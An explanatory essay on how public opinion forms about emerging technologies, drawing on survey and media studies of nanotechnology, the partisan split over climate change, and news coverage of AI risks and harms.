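The most frightening scenario came from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny machines that could build copies of themselves. If they escaped and used everything around them as raw material, they might reduce all life on Earth to "grey goo". In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider audience in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all multiply out of control, and argued for giving up some kinds of research. The villain of Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines.

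People who expected a backlash pointed to earlier ones. The NISE Network's *Public Perception*, written for a group of American science museums, lists nuclear power, GM food and therapeutic cloning as the usual precedents. It treats the scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton as minor, and argues that the real fears in the earlier cases were mainly about ownership. In UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele drew on the example of biotechnology to urge scientists to take their message to the mainstream media before opponents did.

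### Hopeful people who knew very little

In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie interviewed 1,536 Americans by telephone for the first nationally representative survey on nanotechnology, which *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) summarises. On average, respondents got one of three true-or-false questions about nanotechnology right, which is worse than guessing. But 83% felt hopeful about it and 74% were not worried. Four in ten expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and another four in ten expected them to be equal. Of five possible benefits, 57% chose new ways to detect and treat disease as the most important. Of five risks, respondents most often chose losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices as the one they most wanted to avoid (32%), and least often chose the uncontrollable spread of nano-robots.

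About 8% of respondents had read *Prey* or talked about it, and this did not significantly predict how they weighed risks against benefits. This is weak evidence that the novel had no effect, because the 8% amounts to roughly 120 people, too few to reveal a difference of several percentage points, and some of them had only heard about the plot. The audience was also too small to change the national figures much, as with *The Day After Tomorrow*.

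Joy's warning did no better. In a 2001 internet survey, fewer than one in ten of the 3,909 volunteers agreed that 21st-century technologies are "threatening to make humans an endangered species", a phrase from the subtitle of Joy's essay. People who volunteered for online surveys in 2001 were probably keener on technology than most, but the result was similar in a representative survey of 706 Americans three years later. Only 16% agreed that nanotechnology might lead to runaway robots, while 60% agreed that it might lead to a loss of privacy. Americans in focus groups connected the privacy risk to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. People apparently worried most about a danger that resembled one they already knew from the news.

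Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) pooled 22 studies conducted in North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. People who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw the reverse three to one, but 44% were unsure. If both figures describe the same respondents, about 42% saw more benefits and 14% saw more risks. Slides published by the California Department of Public Health (2018) describe this acceptance as stable over time but conditional.

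Although the public was little worried about nanotechnology, Flagg reports that about half of Americans wanted more government regulation of it. Most thought a ban would be an overreaction. When a university proposed a new laboratory in Berkeley, California, city officials began by asking, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" In December 2006, Berkeley became the first American city to regulate nanotechnology.

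### Mental shortcuts

People will give a pollster an opinion about a technology they have never heard of. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans for *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, giving them only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. Although 81% had previously heard little or nothing about it, 89% said whether its risks or its benefits would be greater. In an earlier poll without the description, 47% were unsure. The two neutral sentences may therefore have led about a third of the public to form an opinion, though other differences between the polls could have contributed.

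The best predictor of that opinion was whether nanotechnology made people feel good or bad. Adding this feeling to a statistical model that already included education, politics and prior knowledge raised the share of variation in opinion that the model explained from 18% to 29%. But the feeling and the opinion may be almost the same thing, so this result doesn't explain where either came from.

Scheufele and Lewenstein (2005), in *The public and nanotechnology*, used the survey of 706 Americans to examine the media's role in public opinion of nanotechnology. They argue that people rely on mental shortcuts, including impressions from news coverage, because mastering the science would take more effort than it is worth. Scheufele compares this to choosing a flight. Hardly anyone studies aircraft maintenance, but many people pick a large airline or trust the regulator. In the survey, people who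 followed science news more closely were more supportive of nanotechnology. Knowing more facts about it made no significant difference to support once the researchers controlled for other traits.

We would expect this if favourable coverage left a favourable impression without teaching people much. But people who enjoy science news presumably liked new technology already, and a single survey can't rule out that explanation. People also draw mental shortcuts from sources other than the media. Macoubrie (2005), in *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government*, found that people who lacked information reasoned by analogy with asbestos, dioxin or nuclear power.

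### Does familiarity bring support?

Polls repeatedly found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it most. Some observers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the familiarity hypothesis. The paper's evidence comes from a December 2006 experiment, which Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) describe more fully in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*.

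The experiment had 1,862 participants from a national online panel. About 1,500 read only the two-sentence description. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

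The researchers also asked 30 questions about how society should work to classify people in two ways. Hierarchical people are comfortable with fixed differences in rank and role, while egalitarians are not. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, while communitarians want society to secure everyone's basic needs. The researchers theorize that individualists and hierarchical people play down the risks of technology because taking them seriously would justify restricting markets or blaming those in charge, and that egalitarians and communitarians believe in such risks more readily because they already distrust industry.

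| Participants | Description only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

On average, reading the information made no difference to participants' opinions of nanotechnology. But it made hierarchical individualists more favourable, and both hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians less favourable. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, though there was no detectable divergence between Republicans and Democrats. Most participants had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology, so they seem to have interpreted the same text according to their general attitudes to technology.

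These are small shifts. The four groups that read the information averaged just under 90 members, and the researchers used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Individualism also seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, since the two communitarian groups in the table moved by the same amount. The best-known figures from the experiment show much larger shifts. In Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, balanced information raises the percentage of hierarchical individualists who see more benefits than risks from 61% to 86%, and lowers it among egalitarian communitarians from 61% to 23%. Those percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not the shares of participants who gave each answer.

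The experiment is more convincing as a challenge to the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology saw more benefits than risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that. More likely, a relaxed attitude to risk or an individualistic outlook led people both to like nanotechnology and to take an interest in it.

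Studies that questioned the same people before and after giving them information had seemed to support the hypothesis. In Macoubrie's focus groups, the share expecting benefits to exceed risks rose from 16% to 41% after participants read about the subject. But many had started out undecided, so the rise may not mean anyone abandoned an earlier view. Kahan and colleagues compared separate groups because people questioned twice may change their answers to appear open-minded.

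The experiment suggests that balanced information doesn't reliably make people more favorable toward a technology. But participants read only two paragraphs, so it can't show how opinions change when people use a technology every day for years and find it helpful.

A cultural split is also not inevitable. In a follow-up experiment, *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) presented arguments about nanotechnology from advocates who appeared to hold different values. When the advocates swapped sides, the usual split between participants reversed. When there was no consistent link between an advocate's values and position, the split disappeared. Participants evidently paid attention to who was speaking as well as to the argument.

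### Why the calm doesn't show that media alarm is weak

Nanotechnology was the subject of alarming fiction and expert warnings, but the public encountered little of this material. The lack of public alarm is therefore weak evidence that alarming media have little effect.

*A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) examined 20 American newspapers, nine British ones and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. Articles about risks to health, the environment or society averaged 36.7 a year across both countries, little more than one per outlet. Runaway technology was one of the three main narratives, so the fears behind *Prey* reached the press, but a regular newspaper reader could easily have missed them. In an earlier count by the same researchers, reported in the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*, the *New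 York Times* ran more articles on health and environmental risks than any other American paper, with 13 in five years.

Coverage of risk increased later. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News*, American newspapers and wire services ran 57 risk-focused stories in 2006, up from 36 the year before but still only about one a week in the whole sample. The Wilson Center describes a separate study in which nearly 71% of American news items mentioned a benefit and 24% mentioned a risk, most often the risk of losing money on an investment.

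This record fits Mazur's quantity-of-coverage hypothesis, since little coverage went with little opposition. It can't confirm the hypothesis, because several other conditions for a controversy were also missing. Nanotechnology had no widely known accident and no equivalent of the British campaign against GM food, which gave newspapers someone to blame and shoppers a product to refuse. American nanoscientists were more concerned than the public about some environmental and long-term health effects, but a scientist's concern about particles in the lungs makes a much less interesting news story than a prime minister eating GM food.

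The name was also attached to too many unrelated things. Flagg found nanotechnology in tennis rackets, ski wax, sunscreen and clothing, and the word "nano" on a music player and a bottle of steak sauce. Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, make a similar point about the range of technologies the term covers. Someone who fears self-replicating machines has no obvious reason to avoid a tennis racket. But a vague label could also spread alarm. According to the California slides, people made almost no distinction between different nanomaterials, so one harmful product might have damaged the reputation of all of them.

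The evidence therefore suggests only that a famous essay and a popular novel don't alarm the public by themselves if the daily news rarely covers the subject. In some framing experiments, researchers made sure that people heard about the risks, and the effects were small. In Cobb's experiment during the 2004 survey, positive or negative information changed attitudes by at most 10%. In a later survey described by NC State, discussing risks slightly reduced support among people who had never heard of nanotechnology. None of this evidence shows how months of frightening headlines would have affected public opinion.

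### AI before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, AI had much in common with nanotechnology. The term covered everything from chess programs to spam filters, the worst dangers were hypothetical, and most people encountered them through films. Joy's essay had warned about intelligent robots alongside nanomachines. The null result for *Prey* also resembles the one for science fiction in the 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues. Both come from years when the risk was a minor news subject, so neither reliably shows how fiction affects opinion when the news is full of similar stories. The comparison isn't perfect even for those years, because AI was always the more familiar idea and had featured in robot films for decades.

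AI resembles nanotechnology much less now. In 2006, fewer than one American in five had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, while about three in four respondents to Annenberg's summer 2026 survey had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. People also use AI knowingly and can argue about a particular chatbot or a planned data centre. They can draw on their own experience as a shortcut to an opinion, whereas respondents in 2004 had little more than a general feeling about science. Several of the conditions that kept nanotechnology out of public argument therefore no longer apply to AI, so the public's calm about nanotechnology in the 2000s is poor evidence that frightening coverage of AI will leave people unmoved.

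The label "AI" is still vague, so someone who hears that "AI" has escaped its developers' control may think of an experimental system, a homework chatbot or the software that reads hospital scans. If people distinguish between kinds of AI as little as they did between nanomaterials, a scandal involving one system could make them distrust the others.

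## Climate change and cues from party leaders

Unlike nanotechnology, climate change became a party issue in the United States. Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change until 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The two parties' voters were 14 percentage points apart in 2000 on whether they worried about it a great deal, and 49 points apart by 2017, according to *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. Scientists became more certain over the same years, so new evidence can't explain why Republicans grew more sceptical. The usual explanations involve the party leaders people heard in the news, or the journalists who chose whom to include.

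### How people take cues from leaders

The political scientist John Zaller explained how elite cues work in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His "receive-accept-sample" model has three steps:

1. People receive a message if they come across it and understand it, which happens more often to those who follow politics.
2. They accept it unless they can tell that it conflicts with their values or loyalties. Knowing who said it is often how they can tell.
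3. When a pollster asks a question, they don't look up a settled opinion. They average whatever accepted ideas come to mind, and recent ones come most easily.

If Democratic leaders argue for a carbon tax, a Republican who rarely follows the news may hear the argument from a colleague, not realise where it came from, and find it sensible. A Republican who watches the news every night knows whose idea it is and rejects it. So when party leaders disagree, the voters who pay most attention should be the furthest apart, and when leaders agree, attentive voters in both parties should move the same way.

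Agenda-setting doesn't depend on who is speaking, but in Zaller's model the news matters mainly because it is how most people learn what their party's leaders think. A month of heavy coverage could therefore push the two parties' voters in opposite directions while leaving average opinion unchanged.

The history of climate opinion fits Zaller's model fairly well. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became an increasingly important predictor of environmental concern. People seemed to divide by party only after they had learned about the issue and become familiar with the cues. Zaller later decided that he had overstated the influence of elites. In a 1998 article about the Lewinsky scandal, he wrote that the public could focus on "its own conception of what matters".

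### What moved American concern from 2002 to 2010

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to work out why Americans' concern about climate change rose and then fell. No single pollster had asked about it often enough, so they combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern. The surveys used 14 different questions and had 84,086 respondents in total.

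An Ohio State University summary, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), describes an index whose values correspond roughly to the percentage of Americans who considered climate change a serious threat. The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. The researchers then tested which possible influences could explain these changes.

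| Influence | How the researchers measured it | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills, hearings | Largest |
| The economy | Economic output and unemployment | Second largest |
| Media coverage | Number of stories | Important, but largely a result of the two influences above |
| Campaigning | Climate stories in environmental and conservative magazines, *New York Times* mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* | Little, apart from the film |
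| Science | Journal articles, major reports, popular science magazines | None for journal articles, slight for the rest |
| Extreme weather | Droughts, floods, heatwaves and hurricanes | None |

Statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern about climate change and Republican votes against environmental measures lowered it, according to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012). While concern was rising in 2006 and 2007, Republicans cast fewer of these votes, and senators such as John McCain worked with Democrats on climate bills. Republican opposition then grew to a record level in 2010. The recession came in the same period, and Brulle and Jenkins add in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also drew concern away from the climate.

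If coverage mostly reflects what politicians do, a researcher who compared only coverage and public opinion would credit journalists with an effect that began in Congress. Coverage still matters because hardly anyone reads a senator's press releases, so a statement can worry the public only if somebody reports it.

The influences also overlap. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary presented by Al Gore, could reasonably go in any of three rows of the table. Brulle and Jenkins wrote that it boosted concern "strongly, though briefly" over the following year. They counted it as campaigning, but they measured it by newspaper mentions, which are media coverage, and Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000.

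The model explains nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but that fit may be partly luck, because the model includes many influences and nine years provide only 36 quarterly readings. When the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to the model, a common way to check whether opinion was simply carrying over, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They argue that this check can hide real effects in data like theirs, and they may be right, but the ranking in the table depends on leaving out the previous quarter's concern.

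Democrats may have spoken up about the climate because polls showed that voters were already worried, and the debate over a major bill in 2009 could have prompted both the speeches and the worry. The finding on weather is also uncertain. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle) used a different method and data up to 2013, and found that weather did affect concern. Party leaders and the economy affected concern in both analyses, and media coverage again depended largely on them.

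### Following one side or recoiling from the other

A single index of concern can't show polarisation, because a rise among Democrats and a fall among Republicans would cancel out. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) looked directly at scepticism about climate science, including among Republicans. They argue that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders as well as following Republican ones.

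Their argument starts from news coverage, in which Democratic leaders at times featured in more than half of climate stories. Republican leaders appeared steadily less often after 2001, eventually in fewer than one in ten stories. From the 1990s on, at least 90% of Democratic messages supported climate science or action on the climate. Republican messages were mixed. Fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president, but more than 40% opposed either the science or climate policy during Barack Obama's second term. Republicans following the news therefore heard a clearer message from Democratic leaders than from their own.

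Merkley and Stecula compared these counts with nearly 200 opinion polls, some going back to 1986. Republicans tended to become more sceptical after Democratic leaders appeared more often in climate news. The timing alone didn't show that one caused the other, so they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers.

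This is good evidence that a backlash can happen, but weaker evidence that backlash caused most of the polarisation, because the participants volunteered for online tasks and answered immediately after seeing the message. The counts may also miss cues from the Republican side. In 2007, Gore featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change. If a host mocked him, viewers received a cue from their own side as well as from Gore, but a count of politicians' names would record only Gore.

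Other experiments suggest that exposure to the other political side doesn't usually push people further from it. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested 958 Americans and found few cases in which hostile news had this effect. Gore may have been unusual, since a former presidential candidate is a much stronger signal of party than an unfamiliar website.

Brulle and colleagues found that Democratic statements raised concern overall. This finding and the backlash account can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if the statements raised concern among Democrats and independents more than they lowered it among Republicans. A campaigner watching only the national average would then think the statements were working, even as the gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans widened.

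Party cues in everyday news may be weaker than either account suggests. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte) tested versions of 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without the party cues, on 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on policy opinions. But the experiment measured the effect of single articles, whereas Americans have heard party leaders argue about the climate for decades.

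### Balance as bias

In the 2004 paper "Balance as Bias", Maxwell and Jules Boykoff argued that leading American newspapers had misrepresented climate science by following a normal rule of good reporting, which is to quote both sides of a dispute. When nearly all the experts are on one side, giving the other side equal space makes a fairly settled question look open, a problem known as false balance.

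Merkley and Stecula found that between 1984 and 2014, people or groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles about climate change. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% during the Kyoto debate in 1997 to around 10% in 2014. Only 8% of the articles they checked by hand either treated the doubts as equal to the consensus or leaned towards rejecting it. They say earlier researchers often counted any mention of uncertainty as false balance, or confused opposition to a climate policy with denial of the science.

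The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Boykoff and Boykoff, who published in 2004, were describing the years when talk of uncertainty was most common. The later counts undermine the idea that false balance drove the split between the parties, because the split widened most while the practice was disappearing. They also show that Fox News was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the consensus.

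False balance could still do harm where it occurs. In the experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, it mainly lowered people's estimates of agreement among scientists, and had weaker effects on other climate attitudes. Telling readers about the consensus in the same sitting cancelled these effects. Repetition may also matter. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) found that even people who accept climate science considered a sceptical claim more believable when they encountered it a second time.

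The idea that giving both sides equal space misleads readers doesn't fit AI risk well. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a reporter who quotes both sides may be describing the field accurately. Equal space would be misleading only on narrower points that experts have settled.

### How long accurate beliefs last

In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood investigated why so many people are still wrong about climate change if most coverage of it has been reasonably accurate. They ran an experiment in four waves during the autumn of 2020, with 2,898 participants in the last wave.

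Global Plant Council's *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly* describes the stages. Participants first read real articles from the popular press that reflected the scientific consensus. In the second and third waves, they read one of four things:

- another science article
- an opinion article sceptical of climate science
- a news article about the parties' dispute over climate change
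- an article on an unrelated subject

The fourth wave contained only questions, with no articles. After every wave, the researchers asked people whether climate change was happening, whether humans were causing it, and whether they favoured government action and renewable energy. The researchers assigned the articles at random, which let them work out the effect of each type, as Porter points out in *Science Misinformation*.

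Science articles at first made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change. By contrast, the German experiments on true and false news had changed readers' knowledge without changing their policy views. Evidence that a danger is real may bear more directly on whether to act than most news does.

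The gains had mostly faded by the later waves. All four waves took place in one autumn, so the gains faded within weeks or a few months at most. The effects on the Fox News viewers faded similarly after they stopped watching CNN, as did the effects on Howell's cinema audiences. Wood concluded that people need to hear the same accurate message "again and again", which news organisations are bad at providing because they look for what is new.

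Sceptical opinion articles sped up the loss of the science coverage's benefits. Porter told GW Today (*Study*, 2022) that they "all but eliminated" those benefits. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the consensus after reading the opinion articles. Opinion articles can therefore undo what people learn from news coverage, even when that coverage contains no false balance.

Articles about the party dispute had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, which counts against the view that news about politicians polarises readers. The best counterargument is that by 2020 almost everyone knew where the parties stood on climate change, so one more article gave them no new cue. The same article might have had more effect in 1997. This explanation is plausible, but researchers can no longer test it on readers from that time.

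Newspaper coverage can evidently change what climate sceptics believe. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which sceptics received either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or a control article. Among the 935 who gave usable answers, the climate articles increased belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. The combined gain across beliefs, policy support, personal action and a donation was only 0.07 standard deviations, and nearly all of it came from beliefs.

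### The issue-attention cycle

Public interest in a problem can also fade without anyone arguing against it. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", with environmental problems as his main example. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, coverage shrinks, and attention moves to another problem. Afterwards the issue gets occasional bursts of attention, and it usually keeps somewhat more attention than it had before the cycle began.

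For a while, American climate coverage and public concern rose and fell together. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle said that coverage peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had since fallen to about its 2002 level. The share of people who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010.

Public concern about climate change dropped steeply in 2008, when news coverage was still near its peak, so a decline in coverage did not cause the drop. A recession and growing Republican opposition explain it at least as well as boredom does. Concern rose again briefly in 2009, when the House of Representatives debated a climate bill.

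Downs's account fits worst in treating the public as a whole. By 2017 the share of people who were very worried about climate change was 49 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. At least 49% of Democrats must therefore have been very worried, more than the share of all Americans at the 2007 peak, so interest had recovered strongly among Democrats. Downs's cycle may describe the volume of coverage in the 2000s fairly well, but it can't explain why only some people lost interest.

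If concern about AI risk follows the cycle, a burst of alarm after an incident might not last, even if the danger grows. Judging by climate change, party leaders could sustain that concern, though perhaps among only half the public.

### Could AI risk divide people in the same way?

Since 2023, some people working on AI safety have warned that public opinion on extinction from AI could split as it did on climate change. They argue that people tend to believe what their friends and allies believe, because disagreeing can strain those relationships, and then find reasons to dismiss contrary evidence. Once a belief about AI marks someone as belonging to one side, better arguments may change few minds. They also warn that safety advocates could cause this split by being overconfident or treating doubters as fools, and recommend persuading people patiently while opinions are still unsettled.

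In 2020, roughly a third of Americans disputed that humans were causing climate change, so some versions of the warning, in which half the public became more sceptical, are exaggerated. Opinion on climate change is still split by party, and there are good reasons to think opinion on AI could split the same way.

Republicans' and Democrats' early agreement on AI risk may not last, since they also agreed about the climate before most of them had heard from their leaders. Few people can check a forecast of extinction, so many may look to their party's leaders. The proposed remedies also involve governments restricting a large industry, and American parties already disagree about restricting other industries. AI companies can easily afford a campaign if they want one. If one politician became as closely identified with AI risk as Gore was with the climate, the other party's voters might reject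 the warnings because of who gave them.

The partisan split on climate may have been avoidable. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* points out that American environmentalism is unusually partisan compared with other issues, other countries, and the United States in the 1980s. It concludes that the choices of individual decision-makers matter more than broad structural causes. If that is right, a few leaders could keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, or just as easily make it one.

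People's own knowledge may also make them less susceptible to party cues. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort* (2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of these cues, while thinking harder did not. Daily use of AI may not have the same effect, because people can know how a chatbot behaves at work without knowing what an AI safety law would do.

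A partisan split over AI risk seems possible but far from certain, and it depends heavily on whether party leaders take opposite and consistent positions. Zaller's model also predicts that Republicans and Democrats who follow politics closely would move apart first, while those who pay little attention would still give similar answers. A pollster who looked only at each party's average could miss the start of the split.

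## How general news outlets frame AI risk

How news outlets present AI risk helps determine whether it becomes a partisan issue. Researchers study coverage through content analysis, collecting articles and sorting them by subject, tone or argument. Most recent studies of AI coverage use a language model to sort the articles and people to check a sample. The results describe what outlets published but can't show what people read or came to believe.

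### From business story to daily news

For decades, news coverage of AI was mostly optimistic. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's 2017 analysis of 30 years of AI articles in the *New York Times* found more optimism than pessimism throughout. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), they also found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare. Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) lists a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan and colleagues among several early studies that found far more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of ethics or regulation.

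News coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. According to The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which uses a worldwide news database, online stories about ChatGPT began that day, jumped in early December, levelled off, and then rose almost steadily from 4 January. Web searches for ChatGPT followed nearly the same path, so the timing doesn't show whether coverage or public curiosity drove the other. By early 2023, television stations were running stories about chatbots nearly every day, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

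AI was already in the news daily when two famous warnings appeared in 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included prominent academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

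The letter and the extinction statement were both well suited to news coverage. The letter made a demand that reporters could put to ministers, while the statement was short enough for a headline and came partly from people selling the technology. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that the statement was the most successful appeal of its kind at winning media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public more interested in regulating AI.

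The letters can't have started the surge in coverage, which began months earlier. They may have changed what the coverage was about, but the large studies of AI risk in the news can't show whether they did, because they pool nearly three years of articles and don't compare the weeks before and after each letter. On the Swedish opinion pages, too, the rise began before either letter, and it was steepest for short-term risks.

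The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (April 2024) reported that OpenAI had largely disappeared from TV bulletins. This fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, though mentions of one company are a poor measure of AI coverage as a whole.

### Which harms the news mentions

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count of AI harms in news coverage, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI terms, and kept those from national news outlets. They could download 42,853 of these articles, from 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list every harm that each article attributed to AI and sort the harms into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

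| Type of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, help with weapons | 8.3% |
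| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI acting against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

An article could count in several rows. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories, with about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of everything the researchers downloaded. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles that mentioned a harm. Existential risk's share was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa.

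GPT-4o was not very good at this task. Its average F1 score was 0.60 when compared with labels that two of the researchers had given 1,060 harms by hand. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers judged about 15% of the model's labels plainly wrong, but many of the other mismatches were defensible. They also dropped six of their twelve categories because the model missed too many cases, so existential risk's rank among all twelve is unknown. Errors like these could plausibly turn a true figure of 5% or 10% into 7%, but a figure that low would be very unlikely if the press were preoccupied with extinction.

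Paywalls and dead links stopped the researchers from downloading almost three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so the sample is missing much of the subscription press. It also excludes television and ends in October 2024. Environmental harm came last in the sample, yet by November 2026 opposition to data centres was among the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026). Attention to existential risk may have changed just as much since the data ended.

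The same three researchers ran a second study on six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used GPT-4o to sort harms from 12,385 articles into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. The model did much better than in their first study, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a test set of 300 harms. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm and 31.1% mentioned malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. British outlets mentioned malicious use (38.0%) slightly more often than socioeconomic or environmental harm (36.8%).

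None of these seven categories is specific to extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" along with chatbot mistakes. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, but most of them were about something less drastic than extinction, judging by the 6.7% for North America in the 27-country study. The two studies used the same news database and covered the same period, so neither independently confirms the other where they agree.

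### What left-leaning and right-leaning outlets warn about

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the share of each group's articles that mentioned each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
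| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Moderately right-leaning outlets, which the researchers counted separately, mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group did (40.2%). The outlets furthest to the right are therefore the unusual group. They supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few busy websites could account for much of the difference.

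Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did because the two sides mean different things by it. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers favoured "leftists". Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after facial recognition flagged her as a carjacking suspect. On malicious use, the right warned of the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda", and the left warned that AI could "elevate extremist content". The researchers chose these examples and didn't count how common such language was.

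Within the safety category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, loss of control and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. The gap is small and, if anything, the reverse of the one in climate coverage, where scepticism was most common on Fox News. But the model recorded only which harms an article mentioned, so an article ridiculing fears of extinction might have counted too.

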